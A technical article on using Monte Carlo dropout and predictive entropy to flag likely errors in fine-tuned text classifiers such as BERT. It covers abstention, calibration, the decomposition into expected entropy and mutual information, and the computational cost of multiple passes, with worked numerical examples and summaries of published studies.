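# Dropout-based entropy as a signal of error in neural text classifiers

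## Text classifiers, their errors and the option to abstain

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a customer's message "billing", "technical fault" or "cancellation". Many classifiers are neural networks, which ordinarily return a label for every text, including the texts they get wrong. Dropout-based entropy is a score that can warn that a label may be wrong. To compute it, an engineer runs the network several times on the same text, switching off a random part of the network each time (a technique called dropout), then averages the resulting probabilities and measures how evenly the average is spread over the labels. A more even spread gives a higher score, and engineers hope that wrong labels will tend to have higher scores. A system can then withhold the labels with the highest scores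 and pass those texts to a person.

### From a text to a label

A classifier for customer messages can be built on BERT, the language network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, which means it turns text into vectors of numbers and does not write text. Its developers first trained it on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. This stage needs no labels. To fine-tune BERT, an engineer then adds one output layer and trains the whole network further on messages that people have already labeled. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters, and for three labels the new layer adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights.

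When a message arrives, the software puts a special marker in front of it, and the network's final vector at that marker (768 numbers) stands for the whole text. The output layer turns the vector into one number per label. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

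pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of label k. Suppose the message "I was charged twice and now the app won't open" yields logits of 2 for billing, 1 for technical fault and 0 for cancellation. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the predicted label is billing, the one with the highest probability. That highest probability also serves as the simplest confidence score, under the name softmax response. It is a touchy quantity. If the billing logit rises from 2 to 4 and the others stay put, the top probability jumps from 0.67 to 0.94. The exponential is responsible, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016): small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal.

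Dropout began as a training technique. A large network fitted to a small dataset tends to do well on its training examples and badly on new ones, because its internal units come to depend on one another in ways that suit only those examples. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) reduced this dependence by switching off each hidden unit with probability one half every time a training example was presented. On a set of Reuters news documents with 50 classes, this cut the error rate from 31.05% to 29.62%, a smaller gain than some of the paper's results on speech and images. At test time the full network was used, with the outgoing weights halved to make up for the extra active units. Dropout is still normally on in training and off in use. A single pass is one run with dropout off. BERT's developers used a lower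 dropout probability of 0.1 on all layers and kept it during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned BERT already has the dropout layers needed for random passes.

### Why encoders are still in use

Large language models can classify messages from a written instruction, with no training, but people still fine-tune separate classifiers, mainly because they are cheaper. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four English datasets, scoring them by macro-F1, an accuracy-like measure that gives every class equal weight. On news topics, the best encoder scored 94.6 and the best language model 91.4. On film reviews, the best language model scored higher, at 96.5 against 94.8. Classifying a million film reviews cost $33 with the best encoder and at least $843 with a language model. Newer language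 models have since superseded both of those tested and may have closed the gap on news topics.

Specialised models are not always faster than language models. Roitman's practitioner's handbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), gives response times of 10–70 milliseconds for specialised models and half a second to five seconds for language models. Valdes Gonzalez recorded slower times for encoders running on a small cloud server without a graphics processor. On the long film reviews, GPT-4o had a median response time of 345 milliseconds, compared with 622 for the most accurate encoder.

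Model size also affects the choice of classifier. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which trained encoders and text-generating models in matched pairs, found the encoders better at classification and predicts that this advantage will hold for models of up to a billion parameters. In content moderation, *GLiNER Guard* (2026) proposes compact encoders as a first filter for unsafe text and personal data, because running a large generative moderator on every message is expensive. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) chose a multilingual BERT to judge whether sentences are hard to read, arguing that larger generative models do not consistently beat it at classification.

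Another reason, which bears directly on error warnings, is that a fine-tuned encoder exposes its logits and probabilities, and its owner can switch dropout on. Valdes Gonzalez notes that hosted language models typically return only the label or a provider-specific likelihood figure that is hard to compare across model versions.

### Entropy as a measure of doubt

Entropy puts a single number on how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

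H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. For a two-label classifier that returns (0.9, 0.1), the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. For (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.693, the maximum for two labels, and for (1, 0) it is zero. The maximum for K labels is ln K, so the billing message above, at 0.83 nats, has about three quarters of the three-label maximum of 1.10.

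With two labels, the top probability determines the entropy, which falls steadily as the top probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so the two scores rank any set of texts by confidence in the same order. With three or more labels, the rankings can differ. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a top probability of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. The difference may be small in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals ln K minus the entropy for K labels, and found its results highly correlated with those of the softmax response.

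The entropy described so far is single-pass entropy, which uses the probabilities from one pass with dropout off. Predictive entropy applies the same formula to probabilities averaged over several passes with dropout on.

### A probability that need not be a chance of being right

A softmax probability of 0.9 does not guarantee a nine in ten chance that the label is correct. Softmax turns any logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct label on the training texts. Researchers have to test on new texts whether about nine in ten of those scored 0.9 are labelled correctly, a property called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) noted that networks in 2005 were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks, and reported that the more accurate networks of 2017 were not.

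Hendrycks and Gimpel ran a simple classifier, much smaller than BERT, on 25,000 film reviews. It mislabelled 11.9% of them, with an average top probability of 74% on those errors. They took this as a sign that the probability is misleading on its own. The 74% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong about a quarter of the time when its top probability is 74%. Their image experiment is stronger evidence, because a handwritten-digit classifier gave an average top probability of 91% on pure random noise.

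Gal and Ghahramani (2015) wrote in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that the softmax output is "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence". They illustrated this with an idealised two-class problem. Many different functions fit the training data about equally well but diverge away from it, and a trained network is just one of them. Far from the data, applying softmax to that one function can give a probability of practically 1, while averaging over all the plausible functions gives a moderate probability. Their proposal, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, treats each run with dropout on as a draw from those functions. It needs no change to a network already trained with dropout.

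A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, arises when the text or its label is ambiguous or noisy. Careful readers would disagree on whether the review "The acting is superb and I walked out after an hour" is positive, and thousands more labelled reviews would not settle it. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the network has not learned. An example is the message "My eSIM won't provision", sent to a classifier whose training messages all predate eSIMs. Anyone on the support desk would file it under technical fault, and a few dozen labelled examples might remove the classifier's uncertainty.

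The entropy of one set of probabilities cannot distinguish an ambiguous text from an unfamiliar one, since (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.693 nats in either case. The eSIM message may not even get (0.5, 0.5). A standard classifier learns how labels depend on texts but not which texts are common. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that such models can flag ambiguous inputs but not unfamiliar ones. MC dropout is, in effect, an attempt to overcome this limit without a separate detector.

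### Withholding an answer

Abstention, or selective prediction, requires a score for each text and a threshold. The system withholds the label when the score shows uncertainty beyond the threshold. Coverage is the share of texts that still get a label, and selective risk is the error rate among those labels. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 messages, and the support team withholds the labels for the 200 messages with the highest entropy. If 60 of the errors are among them, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 40 in 800, or 5%, half the original rate. If the team had chosen the 200 at random, about 20 errors would have been among them and the risk would have stayed at about 10%, so the improvement comes entirely from ranking the messages by entropy.

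Abstention is older than neural text classification. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimal rule for when to abstain and described the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c. Answering with a label whose true probability is p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so answering is better than abstaining only when p exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the system answers when p is above 0.8 and otherwise abstains. For two labels, this is the same as answering when the entropy is below 0.50 nats.

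Chow's rule assumes the true probabilities, which no trained network supplies, but applying it does not require their exact values. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that, with a threshold of 0.8, the rule depends only on whether a probability lies above 0.8, not on whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Hendrickx and colleagues add that an accurate ranking of the cases is often enough when thresholding a confidence score. A badly calibrated score can therefore still work well for abstention. Conversely, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* that a constant score equal to the classifier's accuracy is perfectly calibrated but does not help in choosing which predictions to withhold.

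### Three questions that are easy to run together

The claim that an uncertainty score "works" can mean different things. The weakest version is that errors tend to score higher than correct answers. Researchers usually measure this with the error-detection AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel got 82% on the film reviews using only the softmax response, despite its flaws as a probability.

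Whether abstaining lowers the error rate enough to be useful depends on how many errors the classifier makes to begin with and how many texts people have time to read. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifiers for newsgroup posts and Reuters stories both reached an AUROC of 89%, but their error rates were 7.3% and 2.5%. Even perfect abstention could therefore have lowered the error rate on the Reuters stories by at most 2.5 percentage points. In Khallaf and Sharoff's study, withholding the 10% most uncertain sentences raised macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.85, which is a worthwhile gain if someone is available to deal with the withheld sentences.

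Neither result shows that the dropout passes add anything to a single pass, which already yields a softmax response and an entropy without extra computation. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, asked whether the extra computation gives meaningfully better results, using BERT on six language tasks with 30 dropout passes per text. On Valdes Gonzalez's news topics, classifying a million texts with an encoder cost $6 to $10. If every pass cost as much as an ordinary request, which is a pessimistic assumption, 30 passes would cost between $170 and $310, compared with $276 for the cheapest language model in the comparison. A high AUROC for predictive entropy cannot justify that cost unless the softmax response or single-pass entropy of the same trained network does worse on the same texts.

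## Running a classifier many times with dropout on

To apply MC dropout to a text, the software goes through five steps:

1. Put the whole network in evaluation mode, the setting for ordinary use, then return only the dropout layers to training mode.
2. Draw a mask, which switches off each unit in those layers with probability p, the dropout rate.
3. Run the text through the masked network and store the softmax probabilities.
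4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh mask each time, until there are T sets of probabilities.
5. Average them, label by label:

p̄ₖ = (1/T) Σₜ pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾

The first step applies only to dropout layers because some other layers, such as batch normalisation, also behave differently in training mode and would change the output for reasons unrelated to the masks. In the second step, current software usually divides the surviving values by 1 − p so that each unit keeps the same value on average.

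Suppose three passes on the message about the double charge give billing, technical fault and cancellation the probabilities (0.70, 0.22, 0.08), (0.45, 0.47, 0.08) and (0.74, 0.18, 0.08). The average is (0.63, 0.29, 0.08), so the predicted label is billing, even though technical fault had the highest probability in the second pass.

### Where the dropout layers are

BERT and related models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks (12 in the base size). Each block has an attention part, where every word piece takes in information from the others, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word piece's vector separately. In *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021) counted 37 dropout layers in the body of ELECTRA-base, a 110-million-parameter successor to BERT. One follows the embeddings, the input vectors that represent the word pieces. Each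 of the 12 blocks has three more, applied to the attention weights, the output of the attention part and the output of the feed-forward part. The classification head, which turns the final vector into logits, has its own dropout.

Dropout has different effects at these positions. A mask on the attention weights cuts some of the links between word pieces, which changes the input to every later block. A mask in the classification head is applied after the network has finished processing the text, so at a rate of 0.1 it only zeroes about 77 of the 768 numbers in the final vector.

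### Passes as samples from a posterior

The idea of averaging over all the functions that fit the training data comes from Bayesian statistics. There, a training set D yields a posterior distribution over the weights ω, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well, and the ideal prediction is an average weighted by it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Gal and Ghahramani replaced the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω). A sample from q is one trained set of weight matrices with random columns set to zero, as in dropout. They showed that ordinary dropout training, combined with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the posterior of a known statistical model, the deep Gaussian process. On this reading, each pass uses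 a sample from q, and the average over T passes estimates the integral with q in place of the true posterior.

The derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer. BERT does not quite meet this assumption because it has no dropout between the two weight matrices of its feed-forward parts. The theory is therefore a reason to try the method on a fine-tuned text encoder, but experiments are needed to determine whether the passes give a useful warning of errors.

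### A spread that depends on the chosen rate

Critics object that the passes vary by an amount that the engineer has largely chosen. Take a single unit with value v. Under dropout it becomes 0 with probability p and v/(1 − p) otherwise, so its standard deviation is |v|√(p/(1 − p)). That is a third of |v| at a rate of 0.1 and the whole of |v| at 0.5. With the same weights and the same data, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the spread. (Training at the higher rate would also change the weights, so the effect in a real network is less tidy.)

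Ian Osband made the objection in a 2016 workshop paper. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) turned it into a short proof in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dropout training minimises the average loss over the examples. Copying every example a thousand times does not change that average or the weights that minimise it. The dropout rate is also fixed, so the spread across passes stays the same. A Bayesian posterior would narrow, because it would treat each copy as another observation. Osband and colleagues concede that the proof is "somewhat contrived". New labelled reviews, unlike copies, do change the weights, so the spread may well shrink in practice, although the method does not guarantee it.

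Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the method is not Bayesian. They point out that users typically choose the dropout rate that gives the best accuracy, which does not estimate uncertainty. They also fitted a small regression model with ten weights. Dropout can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of this model, one for each combination of weights switched on and off, and none of them matched the true function. Where those versions lay was unrelated to what the data left uncertain. This is a serious objection to calling the passes a posterior, but less of an objection to using them as a warning of error, which only requires wrong answers to rank above right ones in uncertainty.

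For that purpose, the spread must grow in the right places. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on artificial curves, not text. They left a gap in the middle of the training data and compared MC dropout at a rate of 0.15 with two standard Bayesian methods. Both Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, whereas the dropout spread stayed nearly constant throughout. The pattern was the same for four random starting points. Pooling networks trained from different starting points did widen the uncertainty where data were missing, but it requires training several networks.

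Gal and Ghahramani had obtained a more encouraging result on a series of atmospheric carbon dioxide readings. Far beyond the end of the data, their network's predictions were no longer sensible, but the passes showed high uncertainty. Their networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, while those in the main experiments of Djupskås and colleagues had two layers of 32, so the behaviour may depend on the network. Neither result establishes how a text encoder would behave, but together they are a reason not to assume that an unfamiliar message, such as the one about the eSIM, will make the passes disagree.

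### Learned dropout rates

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that a fixed, hand-picked dropout rate is a defect, so in *Concrete Dropout* they make each layer's rate trainable. With a fixed rate, a network can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which must also fit the data.

The obstacle is that training adjusts quantities by following gradients, and a unit that is either on or off has no gradient with respect to p. Concrete Dropout replaces the hard switch with a soft one:

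z = sigmoid[(1/t)(ln p − ln(1 − p) + ln u − ln(1 − u))]

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant. The result z is usually close to 1 (unit off) or close to 0 (unit on), and it exceeds one half with probability p. Because z changes smoothly with p, training can now adjust the rate. The training objective also contains a term that pulls every rate towards 0.5, and this pull weakens with more training examples.

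On artificial data from a straight line with added noise, the learned dropout rates fell as the training set grew, as the theory requires, and so did the model uncertainty. The rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 training points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Osband and colleagues grant that learning the rates improves the approximation, but note that there is still no guarantee of how close it is to exact Bayesian inference.

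*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) applies the method to a transformer that predicts the deformation of a car's bumper beam, with 25 dropout layers that each learn their own rate. An engineer has to build learned rates into a text classifier before training it, so the method can't be used on one that is already in service. Most of the text experiments below use a fixed rate.

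Gal and colleagues also noticed that on a set of standard regression problems, the dropout rate for the input layer always fell to practically zero, while the rates for other layers did not. The best amount of dropout evidently differs from layer to layer, which raises the question of where in a text classifier to use dropout at all.

### All the layers or only the last

Shelmanov and colleagues compared the options directly. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-base on three tasks with two labels each: the sentiment of a sentence, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and whether a sentence is grammatical. For the sentiment task, they used only 2% of the dataset to imitate a shortage of labelled text. They ran 20 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1 and measured how well several scores identified errors. One was the sampled maximum probability, which is the highest class probability after averaging across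 passes. With two labels, predictive entropy gives the same results.

The first row below gives the error-detection AUROC of the softmax response, in per cent. The other rows give the change, in percentage points, from using the sampled maximum probability instead.

| Active dropout layers | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Grammar | Time on sentiment data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax response) | 79.7 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 3.07 s |
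| Last layer, ordinary masks | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 3.17 s |
| Last layer, diverse masks | +3.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 3.33 s |
| All layers, ordinary masks | +3.2 | +5.5 | +3.2 | 65.5 s |

Ordinary masks helped only when every dropout layer was active. With only the last layer active, the passes did not improve on the softmax response, and scores based purely on disagreement between passes were up to 5.6 points worse than it. This is probably because the network has already computed a single representation of the text by that layer. Blanking a random tenth of it adds noise that averages out and carries little information about whether the representation was good. With all layers active, each pass processes the text slightly differently.

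The gains are substantial, but all three datasets were small. The passes might add less to a classifier trained on far more data.

The row for diverse masks is an attempt to get the benefit without the cost. If only the last dropout layer is random, the software can run the body of the network once, keep its output and repeat just the final step, which involves less than 1% of the parameters. The trouble is that ordinary masks make the repeated predictions too similar. Shelmanov and colleagues therefore drew masks from a determinantal point process, a random procedure that favours varied selections. It chooses a set S of units to keep on with probability

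P(S) = det(C_S) / det(C + I)

where C holds the correlations between units, estimated on the training texts, C_S is the part of C that concerns the units in S, and I is the identity matrix. For a pair of units with correlation r, the determinant on top is 1 − r². A pair with a correlation of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.19, against 1 for an uncorrelated pair, so units that duplicate each other are seldom on together. The final mask averages several such draws.

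This matched full dropout on sentiment in about a twentieth of the time, though the gain varied between runs (a standard deviation of 2.4 points). It did not help on grammar. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, tried to improve it by drawing a large pool of masks and keeping a varied subset. They measured the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, where lower is better. On tagging names in text, the faster version came close to full dropout, at 6.08 against 6.04 when they scored each word separately. It remained behind on the same three classification tasks, for example at 17.6 against 14.0 on sentiment. Getting the reported gains on classification still requires running the whole network every time.

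### Too much dropout in the wrong place

Activating dropout in every layer can damage the predictions it is supposed to test. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 transformers with roughly 4 million to 355 million parameters and ran each one 100 times on 200 test items. On half of the items, the models had to judge whether an answer to a factual question was correct, and on the other half, whether a continuation of an everyday scene was the right one. They set the dropout rates for the attention and feed-forward parts separately.

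On the factual items, average accuracy was 80.4% with dropout off and 79.2% at the usual rate of 0.1. Raising the attention dropout rate to 0.6 lowered accuracy to 58.8%. Raising the feed-forward rate to 0.6 instead lowered it to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Accuracy on the everyday scenes barely changed with dropout on, but it was only 50.8% with dropout off, so the models had learned almost nothing that dropout could remove. The result therefore does not support Caiado and Hahsler's conclusion that reasoning withstands dropout better than factual recall.

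At a dropout rate of 0.1, the effect varied widely between models. Ten of the 19 were more accurate with dropout off, and a RoBERTa encoder already specialised for question answering fell from 73.5% to 49.7% with it on. But only three models lost ten points or more, and with 200 test items a loss of two or three points could be chance. The study also scored every pass separately, whereas MC dropout averages the probabilities before choosing a label, which can correct many of the mistakes of single passes. The study did not measure error detection, but its results are still a reason to check that the averaged predictions are about as accurate as those of a single pass before using the passes as a warning.

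The accuracy of GPT-Neo-125M, a small text-generating model, did not vary over the 100 passes. Caiado and Hahsler take this to mean that the dropout masks rarely changed a label, but a configuration error that left dropout off would produce the same result.

### Dropout confined to a small adapter

Many engineers now freeze a network and train an adapter for each task instead of retraining the whole network. An adapter is a small set of additional weights whose output is added to that of the frozen layers. If dropout is active only inside the adapter, the classifier's outputs may hardly differ between passes.

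*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested dropout in a medical model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The model's adapter had 4.38 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the whole model, and a dropout rate of 0.05. Ten passes barely disagreed with one another. Their mutual information, which measures this disagreement, was 0.0001 nats out of a possible 0.693. On 861 questions from a hospital whose images the adapter had not seen in training, predictive entropy over the ten passes reached an error-detection AUROC of 0.856, against 0.862 for the entropy of one ordinary pass, a difference within the margin of error.

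The researchers' explanation is that there is too little dropout, in too small a part of the network, to change the output. This is plausible because the adapter's dropout affects only the correction that the adapter adds, and the frozen layers receive their input intact. When the passes barely differ, their average is almost the same as the single-pass answer, so the two entropies rank the questions almost identically. Running ten passes then takes more compute to get the same score.

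More disagreement would not necessarily have helped. The predictions of five separately trained adapters differed far more, with a mutual information of 0.057 nats, but the entropy of their average had an AUROC of only 0.751. The average was also much less accurate than the single adapter, at 73% against 91%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested one image-and-text model with one adapter size and one dropout rate, and they limit their conclusion to that setup. But the mechanism does not depend on the images, so a text classifier tuned with a small adapter could well behave the same way. Its owner could try switching on dropout in the frozen layers too, if the original developers trained the model with dropout. If they did not, the model may have no dropout layers, and adding some would introduce noise that the weights were not trained with. Gal and Ghahramani's argument covers networks trained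 with dropout, so it does not support this use. Fine-tuning the whole network with dropout on might be enough to adapt it, but that would need testing.

Running ten passes on a few hundred texts takes little compute and is possible in every case. It will show whether the probabilities change at all between passes, and whether the averaged labels are still as accurate as those of a single pass.

### Choosing the number of passes and the rate

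Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, varied the number of passes for a BERT-based classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Macro-F1 was 0.821 with one pass with dropout on, 0.862 with 10, 0.859 with 50 and 0.857 with 1,000. The differences between 10, 50 and 1,000 passes look like noise. A single pass with dropout off scored 0.858, so averaging mostly recovered the performance lost to dropout.

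Those figures are for predicted labels, and uncertainty scores can need more passes. The random error in an averaged probability is inversely proportional to the square root of T. If a label's probability has a standard deviation of 0.10 from pass to pass, the average is typically off by about 0.03 after 10 passes, 0.02 after 20 and 0.01 after 100. Such errors seldom change the predicted label, but they can move a text across an abstention threshold. Sadanandan and Behzadan used 10 passes, Shelmanov and colleagues 20, and Caiado and Hahsler 100.

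Holm and colleagues found that the dropout rate made almost no difference. They tried five rates from 0.1 to 0.5, and after they withheld the 10% most uncertain posts, macro-F1 was between 0.899 and 0.901 at every rate. However, they activated dropout only in the final dropout layer, where it can do little harm and, judging by the ELECTRA results, doesn't help much either. Shelmanov and colleagues found that rates above 0.1 made ordinary MC dropout worse at detecting errors, because the classifier itself got worse. When dropout is active in every layer, the rate used in training is the safest starting point.

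### What the passes cost

When each pass goes through the whole network, running time grows roughly in proportion to T. In Shelmanov and colleagues' test, 20 passes took 21 times as long as one. Khallaf and Sharoff, using a faster graphics processor, measured about 21.1 seconds for 20 passes over each fold of their data (one of five equal parts), against 1.6 seconds for a single pass, or 13 times as long. All the dropout scores they tried took nearly the same time because they use the same passes and differ only in a little arithmetic at the end, so computing predictive entropy adds almost no time once the passes are done.

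That arithmetic can still be slow if the code is poor. Holm and colleagues saved time by storing the output of the earlier layers and repeating only the last part of the network, so 50 passes over their test set of film reviews took 1.4 seconds. Averaging the probabilities added 0.002 seconds, but counting the labels chosen across passes and taking the entropy of the counts added 216 seconds. Tallying 50 labels for each of 10,000 reviews is trivial for a computer, so the delay almost certainly comes from the implementation, not the score.

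Gal and Ghahramani noted that the passes can run at the same time, since they don't depend on each other. In practice, the software puts T copies of the text in one batch and gives each copy its own mask. If the graphics processor has enough spare capacity, the user may wait hardly longer than for a single pass. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cautions that running the passes in parallel may be impossible where computing resources are limited. Running them in parallel also doesn't reduce the total computation, so a service whose processors are already busy would still need many times the hardware to handle the same number of messages.

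## Computing entropy from the passes

After T passes over a text, the software has T sets of class probabilities, which it must reduce to one uncertainty score. The table below shows six ways to do this, using the three passes on the double-charge message. Those passes gave (0.70, 0.22, 0.08), (0.45, 0.47, 0.08) and (0.74, 0.18, 0.08), with an average of (0.63, 0.29, 0.08). In the formulas, pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the probability of label k in pass t, p̄ₖ is its average over the passes, K is the number of labels, and vₖ is the share of passes in which label k had the highest probability.

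| Score | Formula | Double-charge message |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ | 0.85 |
| Expected entropy | (1/T) Σₜ H(p⁽ᵗ⁾) | 0.81 |
| Mutual information | predictive entropy − expected entropy | 0.04 |
| Sampled maximum probability | maxₖ p̄ₖ | 0.63 |
| Probability variance | (1/K) Σₖ (1/T) Σₜ (pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ − p̄ₖ)² | 0.011 |
| Vote entropy | −Σₖ vₖ ln vₖ | 0.64 |

Sampled maximum probability is the only one that falls as doubt grows, so studies usually subtract it from 1.

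Predictive entropy and expected entropy are easy to confuse. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the probabilities averaged across passes, while expected entropy is the average of each pass's entropy. Khallaf and Sharoff summarise one of their scores as "MC Dropout-averaged entropy over probabilities", which sounds like expected entropy, but the formula in their appendix is predictive entropy.

### Hesitation and disagreement

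Predictive entropy can be high because each pass hesitates between labels or because the passes disagree with one another. A short derivation separates the two. Since p̄ₖ is the average of the pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾,

H(p̄) = −(1/T) Σₜ Σₖ pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ ln p̄ₖ

Replacing ln p̄ₖ with ln pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ − ln(pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾/p̄ₖ) gives

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ H(p⁽ᵗ⁾) + (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ ln(pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾/p̄ₖ)

Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information. The mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the passes' distributions from their mean. This divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so predictive entropy is never below expected entropy, and the two are equal only when every pass returns the same probabilities.

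Mutual information came into use as a score through active learning, in which a program chooses the unlabelled examples that people should label next. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to choose the example whose label would most reduce the uncertainty about a model's parameters. Calculating that reduction directly requires entropies over all the parameters and a model update for every candidate example and every label it might receive. But mutual information is symmetric, so they could instead calculate how much knowing the parameters would reduce the uncertainty about the label. This is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, which requires only entropies over a handful of labels. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, so many papers call the score BALD. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani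 (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, then estimated it from dropout passes with the formula in the table.

Three invented texts, each with two possible labels, show how the parts behave. The first column gives the first label's probability in each pass.

| Passes | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
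| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

The first two texts have the same predictive entropy for different reasons. On the first, every pass gives the two labels roughly equal probability, as might happen with the review that praises the acting and reports a walkout. On the second, every pass gives one label a probability close to 1, but half the passes favour one label and half favour the other. On the third, every pass gives the same label a high probability, and the scores are the same whether that label is right or wrong.

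Researchers often read expected entropy as data uncertainty and mutual information as model uncertainty, as Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) note in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. This reading depends on the passes giving different outputs when the model lacks relevant training. A network whose training data never included the word "eSIM" could return 0.5 in every pass, and its model uncertainty would then appear as expected entropy.

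Text studies disagree about which kind of uncertainty each score measures. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe sampled maximum probability and probability variance as measures of model uncertainty that ignore data uncertainty, and mutual information as a measure of total uncertainty. Two of these three descriptions are inconsistent with the formulas. If every pass gives both labels a probability of 0.5, the passes agree completely, but sampled maximum probability still takes its most uncertain value and mutual information is zero. Khallaf and Sharoff also class sampled maximum probability as a measure of model uncertainty, and predictive entropy as a measure of total uncertainty. With their two labels, however, both scores rank the sentences in the same order.

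In principle, predictive entropy is better suited to detecting errors than mutual information. A calibrated classifier that returns 0.5 is wrong half the time, but if all its passes return 0.5, the text gets the lowest possible mutual information. That low score suits active learning, because labeling a truly ambiguous text does little to improve the model, but a search for errors should rank such a text near the top. Vazhentsev and colleagues observe that finding misclassified texts requires both data and model uncertainty, while finding unfamiliar texts requires only model uncertainty.

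The number of passes also affects the scores. With one pass, mutual information is zero because the average is the pass itself. If the passes differ only slightly, the estimate from T passes averages about 1 − 1/T of its long-run value, or 80% with 5 passes and 95% with 20. This lowers every text's score by nearly the same proportion, so it hardly affects the ranking of texts by mutual information, but a threshold set using 20 passes will be too high for a service that runs 5. Predictive entropy is too low by the same absolute amount, which is usually a small part of the total.

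### Variance as a measure of disagreement

Probability variance and mutual information both measure disagreement between passes, but on different scales. For small differences between passes,

mutual information ≈ ½ Σₖ varₖ / p̄ₖ

where varₖ is the variance of label k's probability across the passes. Dividing by p̄ₖ gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. Suppose there are two labels, and the passes alternate between 0.97 and 0.99 on one text and between 0.49 and 0.51 on another. The probability variance is 0.0001 for both. The mutual information is 0.0027 nats for the first text and 0.0002 for the second, about 13 times less.

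This difference had little effect in Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests on text, which kept dropout active in every layer. On sentiment, the area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better) was 12.9 for probability variance, 13.0 for mutual information and 14.0 for sampled maximum probability. On grammar, the areas were 44.4, 45.1 and 43.0 respectively, which changes the order. The gaps between measures were smaller than the standard deviations between training runs, which were about 2 points on sentiment and 5 to 6 on grammar, so these results do not favour any of the three.

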